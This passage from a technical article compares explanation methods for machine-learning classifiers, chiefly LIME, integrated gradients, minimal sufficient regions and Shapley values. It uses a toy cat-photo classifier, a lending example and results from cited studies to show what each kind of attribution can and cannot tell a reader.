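To restate it, a reader has to know that the 0.14 belongs to a second model, since the classifier contains no such number. They also have to know what "missing" meant. Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that blacking out a toucan's body, which is already black, changes little, so LIME may give the body too little weight. Replacing a superpixel with its average colour causes a similar problem. Its pixels are similar to begin with, so the replacement may hardly alter it, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that an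 important superpixel could end up with a weight near zero.

An earlier theoretical analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that even a slight change in LIME's kernel width affects both the size of the weights and the scale of the explanation. The paper recommends not paying too much attention to the exact values.

Finally, the reader needs to know how closely the surrogate imitates the model. The usual measure, R², is roughly the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces, and 1 is a perfect fit. In the cat example it is 0.71 when all eight pictures count equally. Real surrogates often fit less well. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The median R² was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations were below 0.5. A high R² only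 shows a good fit within the chosen neighbourhood. The narrow surrogate for the cat fits its four pictures perfectly but doesn't show that the ear and the whiskers matter together.

Checking the bar requires making many variants of the photograph, running the classifier on all of them and repeating the fit. A single edit isn't enough: covering the ear in the full photograph leaves the score at 0.9, but this doesn't refute the 0.14, which accurately reports the surrogate's weight. The claim behind a minimal region can be checked with just one edited picture, at least once the filling has been settled.

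### Who chooses the pieces?

LIME can only assign weights to the pieces it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels can't explain the label.

LIME's weights also depend on how the superpixels divide an object. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that scores 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. In a wide neighbourhood, each superpixel gets about 0.5 if the shape is spread over two, even if only a sliver falls into the second, and about 0.125 if it is spread over four. Yet blacking out any one of the four would still take the score from 1 to 0.

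Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tried several ways of dividing biological images into superpixels, and the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly depending on the method. Quickshift, the software's default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the superpixels by hand, because automatic ones work badly in noisy images or when one object partly covers another.

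In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two kinds of superpixel against boxes around the printed text and against plain grids. They also ran LIME repeatedly on each document and measured how well the rankings of the pieces agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time.

| Pieces | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate |
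|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain grid, 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Telnoff and colleagues got the most consistent LIME explanations by dividing the document into a 4-by-4 grid, regardless of where the text was. Agreement fell when they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids. They credit the gain in consistency to pieces that follow the document's structure, but much of it probably comes from having fewer weights to estimate.

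The text boxes did make one shortcut easier to see, and the grid can't explain that benefit. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that differ by class, and models learn to rely on the codes instead of the content. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first for 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five pieces for only five of those 15, and its average rank for the other ten was about 39. A person looking at the superpixel version would very likely have missed the shortcut.

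### Running it twice

Because LIME makes its variants at random, two runs on the same input give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". How robust it is depends on the data, the pieces and what one compares.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They counted how many features, starting from first place, each method ranked in a reliable order. When the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, SHAP reliably ranked more features than LIME for every case in two of the datasets. In the other two, LIME reliably ranked at least as many as SHAP for 36 and 16 per cent of the cases. LIME still did much better than random rankings.

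LIME looks more stable in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which reports ten runs on each of 100 photographs. Agreement between runs on the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run used the same superpixels, so this score doesn't include variation from dividing the photograph differently. LIME's stability on one type of model is also a fairly poor guide to its stability on another. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), its stability scores for two types of classifier had a correlation of only about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own method.

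Patel compared this noise with the effect of a deliberate change. The model stayed the same, but Patel replaced each person's exact age with the middle of an age bin, using three, five or ten bins and two ways of drawing them, for six conditions in total. In one of them, everyone aged between 44 and 90 became 67. Patel then measured how much the weight for age moved in 120 people's explanations, and how much it moved when LIME ran again on the original ages.

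On the raw scale, LIME's change exceeded its own run-to-run noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. SHAP's change exceeded its own noise in all six. So someone with one LIME chart from before the new ages and one from after usually couldn't tell whether a difference came from the new ages or from running the program again. The new ages did have a small effect on LIME, which showed up when Patel used the same random variants before and after. LIME's straight-line fit may also smooth over the jumps between bins.

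Between two LIME runs on unchanged data, age's share of the total weight typically changed by less than half a percentage point, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. LIME was still 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. Patel tested one dataset, one feature and one model, with LIME's usual binning switched off, so the exact figures may differ in other settings.

More variants reduce this noise. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights settle as the number of variants grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, which makes it impractical for 60 superpixels. In practice, far fewer variants seem to be enough for a fairly steady ranking. But even with unlimited variants, someone would still have to choose the pieces, filling and width. In the cat example, which has no random noise, changing the width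 alone changed which patch came first.

### The case for LIME

LIME uses only a model's scores, so the same kind of chart can explain a neural network, a random forest or a system whose owner keeps the code secret. Anchors and the search for sufficient input subsets also use only scores. Methods based on slopes work for fewer models. For smooth models, integrated gradients summed over the superpixels often pick out pieces similar to LIME's, but they show nothing for a random forest, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

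LIME also works in simple cases where we know what it should find. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the model is a weighted sum, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's, and that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from noise. This is compatible with Amoukou and Brunel's criticism, which concerns features that the model uses for other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words on average.

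The pieces can be things everyone recognises, which is easiest with text. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed showing users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is, so that they could at least spot the worst fits. Even a rough fit can be enough to reveal a bad model. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that for one message the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A reader doesn't need to know what a surrogate is to see that the word has nothing to do with religion, and the exact length of its bar hardly matters.

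## What does an integrated-gradients map say about a model?

Integrated gradients adds up the network's own slopes, without using a second model, and the resulting attributions account for the difference between two of the network's actual scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) because the slope at the input can be zero even for a feature that accounts for the whole difference in score.

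Their example is a network with a single input, *x*. The score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger *x*, which researchers call saturation. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that used the slope as the attribution would give *x* no credit, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

The cat photograph has the same problem. The ear and the whiskers are interchangeable, so each has a slope of 0 at the full photograph, while the fur has a slope of 0.2. Yet hiding the ear and whiskers together lowers the score by 0.6. Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks one image classifier's score as a photograph brightens from black to normal. The score rises quickly while the picture is still dark, then barely changes.

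### From the blank picture to the full one

Integrated gradients measures the slopes all the way along this route instead of only at the end. The attribution of feature *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

Here *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ are the values of feature *i* in each. The number *α* is the position along the straight path from the baseline (0) to the input (1). With a black baseline, *α* = 0.5 is the photograph at half brightness. The fraction with the ∂ signs is the slope of the score *f* for feature *i* at that point, and the integral is the average of this slope over the whole path. The attribution is therefore the feature's change from baseline to input, multiplied by this average slope.

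A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* equally spaced pictures:

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × sum over *k* = 1, …, *m* of [slope for feature *i* at *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)]

For the cat, a natural baseline is the picture with all three patches hidden, and on the path from there all three fade in together:

| How far the patches have faded in | Cat score | Ear's slope | Whiskers' slope | Fur's slope |
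|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Each patch goes from 0 to 1, so its attribution is its average slope: 0.3 for the ear, 0.3 for the whiskers and 0.2 for the fur. These add up to 0.8, which is the full photograph's score of 0.9 minus the blank picture's 0.1. With only 20 steps, the attributions are approximated as 0.285, 0.285 and 0.2, or 0.77 in total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 per cent of the exact result, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total attribution with the difference between the two scores, and adding steps if it doesn't match.

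Integrated gradients divides an actual change in the model's score into these three numbers. LIME produced the same numbers when all eight pictures counted equally, but they were the weights of a simpler model that imitates this one.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of editing images. So they started from axioms, which are properties they think every attribution method should have.

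*Sensitivity* has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A feature that the model never uses must get zero. A feature that the model does use can also get zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

*Implementation invariance* means that two networks with the same score for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. Two networks that agree only on ordinary photographs could still get different maps, because they could respond differently to the half-faded pictures along the path.

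*Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline. During each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum of every feature's slope times that feature's small change. Adding up these products over all features and steps gives the whole difference in score, and adding them up separately for each feature gives that feature's attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that attributions therefore have a sign and the same units as the score, so an attribution of 0.3 is 0.3 units of the change in the score, and a negative one counts towards a decrease.

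But completeness fixes only the total. If the ear fades in fully before the whiskers start, the ear gets 0.6, the whiskers 0 and the fur 0.2, which also adds up to 0.8. One can also keep the straight path and divide each step's gain differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as dividing each gain roughly in proportion to the slopes, and another method as using their squares. For the cat, squaring gives the ear and whiskers about 0.32 each and the fur about 0.16, which again adds up to 0.8.

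We also can't infer from completeness how the score would respond if a feature of the input changed. A second classifier in which the ear and the whiskers each add 0.3, instead of being interchangeable, would get exactly the same attributions as the first. But covering the ear would lower the second classifier's score by 0.3 and leave the first one's at 0.9. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result: for models as flexible as neural networks, attributions that satisfy completeness and one other common axiom can be no better than guessing at predicting how the score responds to changes near the input. Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. If a score climbs from 0.1 to 0.95 as a photograph brightens and then falls to 0.9 as it becomes overexposed, brightness gets an attribution of +0.8, although more brightness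 would lower the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only methods of this type, which add up slopes along some path, satisfy their axioms, and that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The first claim is false as stated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the error to a theorem borrowed from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. There, more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's score can fall. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score. They also noted that other researchers had found further single paths that satisfy all the original axioms, though these are less simple. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn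 later proved that several other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients.

The justification for integrated gradients is sound, but it depends on which axioms one accepts. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole score to the first number, because it is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, credits half to each number. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

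### One pixel's colour, written out

Suppose a pixel in the cat's whiskers has an attribution of 0.002. Its colour then means something like this:

As we brighten the whole photograph evenly from black to its full brightness, the cat score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At each small step, we credit every pixel with its small change in brightness times the slope of the cat score with respect to that pixel's brightness. This pixel's credits add up to 0.002.

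To explain what an integrated-gradients map shows, a reader has to know what the baseline was, and that each number is a share of the difference between the model's scores for the picture and for the baseline. The second point matters less if the baseline's score is close to zero, because the attributions then nearly add up to the picture's score. The reader also has to know that the gradients come from a series of artificially darkened pictures, most of which nobody would ever see. Some maps show only the size of each attribution and not its sign, so even a reader who knows all this can't tell whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

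A reader can easily check the total by running the model on the photograph and the baseline. Checking a single pixel's share is much harder because it requires the slopes along the whole path. Covering the pixel tests a different claim, and so does covering the ear to check its 0.3.

In *Saliency Cards*, a proposal for standard documentation of heat-map methods, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) also use the term semantic directness. They count integrated gradients and LIME among the less direct methods, and their example of a direct output is a minimal sufficient set of pixels. They suggest that direct outputs "might be more intuitive" for people without machine-learning training, but they had found no evaluation that tests for directness. Their evidence comes from interviews with nine people, in which those who had to explain results to biologists or business clients gave directness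 a high priority.

### Why black pixels get nothing

The formula multiplies the average slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero for every black pixel, so its attribution is zero whatever its slope. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with an image of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark on the map. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the same problem for an image of a blackbird.

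Boggust and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where black pixels can be the sign of a fracture. Software with the usual black baseline would mark those pixels as unimportant. The attributions still have to add up to the full difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and for the baseline, so all the credit goes to the brighter pixels around the fracture. A radiologist they interviewed worried that a software vendor might set such a parameter wrongly, with life-or-death consequences.

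The problem also occurs with data other than images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

These zeros occur because the baseline represents the absence of information, and a method that measures differences from it shouldn't attribute anything to absent features. But black sometimes carries information. *Saliency Maps* describes a related experiment in which researchers added the same constant to the pixels of every image and adjusted a second network to cancel it out. The two networks made identical predictions, but their integrated-gradients maps differed. Shifting the baseline by the same constant would have made the maps identical.

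The cat shows how much depends on this choice:

| Baseline | Its score | Ear | Whiskers | Fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches hidden | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All patches half faded | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Only the ear visible | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The last row, for instance, explains why this photograph scores higher than a picture of an ear. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it states the question being asked. That only helps readers who know what the baseline was. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) want researchers to report the baseline and the path with every such map, since the numbers have no meaning without them.

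### Choosing another baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal. A low score isn't enough, because tiny, carefully designed changes can give a photograph of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the map could show traces of those changes.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. One sets every pixel to the value farthest from its own. No pixel then gets zero credit just for matching the baseline, but the result resembles a photographic negative, which hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring barely changes the others. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those get almost no credit.

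A common response is to average the attributions over several baselines. A tutorial for the software library TensorFlow uses one black and one white image. Expected gradients, a better-known version, draws its baselines from the training photographs, so that no single colour always counts as "missing". For the cat, averaging over the blank picture and the one with only the ear gives attributions of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2. The reader also has to know that their total, now 0.5, is the photograph's score minus the average score of the two baselines.

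Because expected gradients averages over randomly drawn baselines, two runs can differ, and its total is less exact for the same number of samples. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) says that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

Experiments haven't settled which baseline is best. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a test on 1,000 photographs that removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the score fell. Training photographs, random noise and a blurred image all did well as baselines. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent missing pixels in the same way. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about equally,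 and only slightly better than a random map.

In medicine, an attractive baseline would be the same patient without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if the baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient's data only in the features that cause the prediction, those features get all the credit. This is nearly true by construction, since features with the same value in both always get zero credit, but such a baseline is hard to produce.

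### The pictures in between

In the cat example, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.65 while the patches are less than half visible, so more than two thirds of the total comes from the fainter half of the path. The effect can be stronger in real classifiers, where *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that the large slopes occur in the darkest pictures. A map drawn over a bright photograph may therefore mostly show how the network's score changes across very dark versions of it. Those versions are unlike the training data, so Hase and colleagues' worry about masked inputs applies here too.

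With text, the in-between inputs are even stranger, because they don't correspond to any word. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the path usually runs from a list of zeros to that list. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the list of zeros isn't a valid input either, but say it works well because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) mention the marker for missing text as another possible baseline.

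*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys many other paths that researchers have proposed. One starts with a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. Others use an image generator to keep the pictures in between realistic. These paths may make the numbers more trustworthy, but what a pixel's number means also takes longer to explain, because "brighten the whole photograph evenly" is about the simplest path there is.

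### Why the maps look scattered

Integrated-gradients maps of photographs often look like a cloud of bright and dark dots. Researchers generally blame the slopes, which can change abruptly between two almost identical pictures. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains that adding up the slopes along one fixed path can accumulate this noise and produce "speckled" maps.

Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so a network that uses one gains little from using the one beside it. The map can then credit scattered pixels, even if the network responds to the whole patch. The formula multiplies each pixel's slope by its difference from the baseline, so the photograph's texture shows up in the map. For example, with a black baseline and equal slopes, a bright pixel gets more credit than its darker neighbour.

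*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reduces the noise by changing the path. The guided path brings in the least important pixels first, whereas the straight path brightens all pixels at the same rate. In an example with a flower pot, this leaves fewer dots outside the pot. Another method, XRAI, adds up the attributions within regions and highlights the regions with the largest sums. Because of completeness, each sum is the region's share of the difference between the two scores. A single dot is much harder to interpret. For a network that grades eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the damaged spots on the retina and positive ones around their edges. They took this to mean that the network relies mainly on the edges, but most people would not understand "negative" that way.

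### What the method does well

Because the attributions add up to an exact total, people can sum them over any group of features. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs −3 per cent. LIME's weights don't generally add up to any quantity in the original model.

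Integrated gradients has no sampling noise, so with a fixed baseline and number of steps it gives the same map every time, unlike LIME, for which Patel measured differences between runs. Boggust and colleagues also found it faster, taking about a tenth of a second for one photograph on a graphics card, compared with about ten seconds for LIME.

Developers have used integrated gradients to find faults in models. In another molecule network, several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. A design flaw had kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about bonds. A model that sorted questions by the type of answer they need had learned sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Anyone can see that this is odd, as with LIME's "Posting".

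Integrated gradients doesn't address how features interact or what logic the network follows, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, so the interchangeable ear and whiskers look like two independent contributions. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on word importance often don't specify who the explanation is for, but that the intended user is typically a model developer rather than a non-expert.

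## Which conclusions does each kind of explanation support?

For the cat photograph, integrated gradients with a blank baseline gives the ear 0.3, the whiskers 0.3 and the fur 0.2. LIME gives the same numbers when all eight pictures count equally. At a threshold of 0.6, the minimal regions are the ear and the whiskers. These outputs are correct, and they all seem to show that the ear and the whiskers matter most. But a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from any of them about what would happen without the ear.

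### Six questions about one photograph

The table lists questions a reader might ask and what they can conclude from each output. The last column comes from running the model itself.

| Question | Minimal regions | LIME, equal weighting | Integrated gradients | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which part was enough for "cat"? | The ear alone, or the whiskers alone | Can't tell | Can't tell | The ear or the whiskers |
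| Which part was needed? | No single patch, if the reader sees both regions | Can't tell | Can't tell | No single patch, but hiding both the ear and the whiskers destroys the answer |
| What happens if I remove only the ear? | Probably still "cat", if the reader sees both regions | Can't tell | Can't tell | The score stays at 0.9 |
| What happens if I increase or decrease a feature slightly? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Fading the fur lowers the score; fading the ear changes nothing |
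| How much did the ear count? | Can't tell | 0.3, on average over the eight pictures | 0.3 of the 0.8 gained between the blank and the full picture | No single number |
| Does this hold for other photographs? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Only more tests would show |

Covering the ear doesn't change the score, although its attribution is 0.3. The fur has the smallest attribution, but it is the only patch that lowers the score when covered on its own, from 0.9 to 0.7. Someone who used the ranking to decide which patch to cover would start with the two that make no difference on their own.

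Readers can't tell from LIME weights or integrated-gradients attributions which parts of a picture are enough for the classification, either. For a picture of the ear alone, LIME's simple model predicts 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. Adding the ear's integrated-gradients attribution to the blank picture's score gives 0.4. Both are below the threshold, but the classifier's actual score for the ear alone is 0.7, which is above it.

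Minimal regions are more useful for the first three questions, as long as the reader sees all the regions. If uncovering a patch never lowers the score, as is true here, the score falls below the threshold only when at least one patch in every region is hidden. At a threshold of 0.6, this means hiding both the ear and the whiskers, but at 0.8 hiding the fur is enough. A reader who is shown only the ear can't work this out and may well assume that the ear was necessary.

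The ear is enough without being needed, but a feature can also be needed without being enough. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that answers "yes" when 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5. If all three are 1, the sum is 0.6 and the answer is "yes". Setting the first feature to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2, so that feature is needed, but it isn't enough because it contributes only 0.4 on its own.

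They also tested the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest in models that predict income or credit outcomes. To test whether a feature was needed, they changed only that feature and looked for values that reversed the model's decision. To test whether it was enough to produce the decision, they held it fixed and changed the others. The top features were often neither needed nor enough. On two of the three datasets, they found more reversals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three.

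The disagreement was larger for a model that uses over 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. LIME ranked patients' main complaints highest, while SHAP ranked their demographic details highest. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third reversed more predictions than changing the one it ranked first. So rankings can mislead for a real model as well as for the contrived cat formula. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* similarly finds that many common methods don't reliably identify which features are enough for a prediction or which are needed for it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) applies both ideas to groups of features instead of single ones, so it can detect cases like the ear and the whiskers.

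### Does a positive number mean that more is better?

Suppose a lender's score depends only on *x*, the applicant's existing borrowing in tens of thousands of dollars:

*f*(*x*) = 3*x* − *x*²

Some borrowing raises the score, perhaps because it creates a record of repayments, but too much lowers it. The score rises from 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0, to 2 for an applicant at *x* = 2. The slope, 3 − 2*x*, falls steadily from 3 to −1 between these points, so its average is 1. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in *x*, which is 2, to give an attribution of +2.

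An applicant who took this to mean "borrow more" would do worse, because the score at *x* = 2.1 is 1.89. The best score is 2.25, at *x* = 1.5. A zero attribution can mislead in the same way. At *x* = 3 the attribution is 0 because the score is 0, the same as at the baseline, but the slope there is −3.

Switching to another attribution method with the same guarantees wouldn't help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that if a model depends on a single feature, any method that satisfies completeness and gives unused features zero must credit that feature with the whole difference between the two scores. Here that is +2, whatever the curve does in between. The paper also shows that for nearly linear models, such methods give a feature roughly the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline, if they meet two further technical conditions.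 The sign is then a much better guide to direction, at least for a feature above its baseline.

Bastings and Filippova recommend using "sensitivity" for how much a change in the input would change the output, and "saliency" for how much an input contributed to this particular prediction. The slope of −1 measures sensitivity and the attribution of +2 measures saliency, so they don't contradict each other.

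Bilodeau and colleagues proved how little one can infer about sensitivity from such an attribution. They imagine a user who sees the attribution and has to choose between two claims about the model, for example that the score rises when the feature increases slightly, or that it falls. The user follows some rule, such as "positive means rising". The rule has one success rate for models where the first claim is true and another for models where the second is true, each taken from the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for both, and always choosing "rising" gives 100 and 0. In either case the two rates add up to 100 per cent. The theorem is that no rule based on the attribution can do better:

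success rate for "rising" + success rate for "falling" ≤ 100%

This depends on three conditions. First, the attribution method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image or a row of zeros usually does. Third, the set of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

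The lender's score illustrates the proof. A different model, *f*(*x*) = *x*, also goes from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the applicant's value, so its attribution is also +2, but its score rises with more borrowing. We can also keep the original curve from *x* = 1 upwards and replace the rest with a straight line from 5 at *x* = 0 to the curve at *x* = 1. The model's behaviour near the applicant is unchanged, but the attribution is now 2 − 5 = −3. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for any combination of nearby behaviour and attribution.

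The theorem concerns what a user can rule out without knowing more about the model, so it doesn't show that every attribution is useless. If the model is linear, the usual methods describe it correctly. But the problem also occurs outside extreme cases. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope at *x* = 1 had opposite signs for at least a quarter of these curves.

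The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tables of data and three image collections. They tested how well attributions predicted whether increasing a feature would help more than decreasing it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The image tests used single pixels, and LIME made small random changes to the input values instead of hiding superpixels, so these results may not apply to the usual LIME display.

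Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers drew a conclusion that Shapley values alone don't support. Because the values for certain eligibility rules were close to zero, the researchers concluded that those rules had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. For example, if a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark and its score can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the reaction over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The search for a minimal region also runs the model on altered inputs, but it shows only which part of the input is enough for the model's decision. Bilodeau and colleagues mention Fong and Vedaldi's masks and Shitole and colleagues' graphs as promising, though nobody had yet proved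 when such methods are reliable.

### How much did the ear count?

LIME weights do have a fairly plain meaning in one special case. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the values on which the weights settle as the number of variants grows. The general formula is complicated, but if the neighbourhood is so wide that all variants count equally, it reduces to

weight of a piece = 2 × (average score when the piece is visible − average score over all variants)

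For the ear this gives 2 × (0.8 − 0.65) = 0.3, which is also the difference between the average scores with and without the ear. A caption could read, "In random versions of this photograph with about half the patches hidden, the cat score is 0.3 higher on average when the ear is visible." Most people could follow that and check it for three patches. With the default width, the caption would also need an explanation that some versions count more than others.

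Garreau and Mardaoui also explain why LIME and integrated gradients can give similar explanations. For a linear model, a superpixel's LIME weight is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times its difference from the replacement colour, whatever the width. Integrated gradients gives the same total over the superpixel if its baseline is the picture with every superpixel replaced. For other smooth models, the match is only approximate. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-ranked superpixels from each method on 1,000 small images, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one list. The score was 0.99 for a very simple network and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On 1,000 larger photographs, three standard networks scored between 0.35 and 0.43, so the two lists typically shared about three superpixels. Random lists would score about 0.05.

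The weights differed considerably even for superpixels that appeared in both lists. Someone who sees both explanations can therefore trust a superpixel's presence in both lists more than the size of its weight.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put LIME, SHAP, minimal regions and many other methods into a common framework. Each of the 26 methods they cover removes parts of the input and records what the model does. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which aspect of the model's behaviour they record, and how they summarise the results. In the cat example the first two choices are fixed, so only the summary varies:

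| Summary of the same eight scores | Ear | Whiskers | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when only this patch goes | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rise when this patch joins a blank picture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average score when this patch is visible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| LIME, all pictures equal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Smallest sufficient region at 0.6 | one answer | another answer | not included |

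Every row is a reasonable answer to "how much did it count?", but the rows differ on which patch comes first. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME can produce every row except the third and the last, depending only on how it weights the variants. Their framework doesn't include integrated gradients, because that method uses slopes instead of removing anything. Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here because of how the cat formula scores partly faded patches, and a real network could score them differently.

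Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values because these divide the whole change in score among the features and account for their interactions. Removing one feature at a time can give every feature in an important group a value near zero, as with the ear and the whiskers. They also warn that methods that select a region may pick only one of several correlated features, which could mislead users.

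Correlated features are a problem for rankings too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. If ears and whiskers nearly always appear together in the training photographs, one network may rely more on ears and another, equally good network more on whiskers. Faithful rankings would then put ears above whiskers for the first network and below them for the second, so the ranking would not be stable.

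### Two correct explanations of one review

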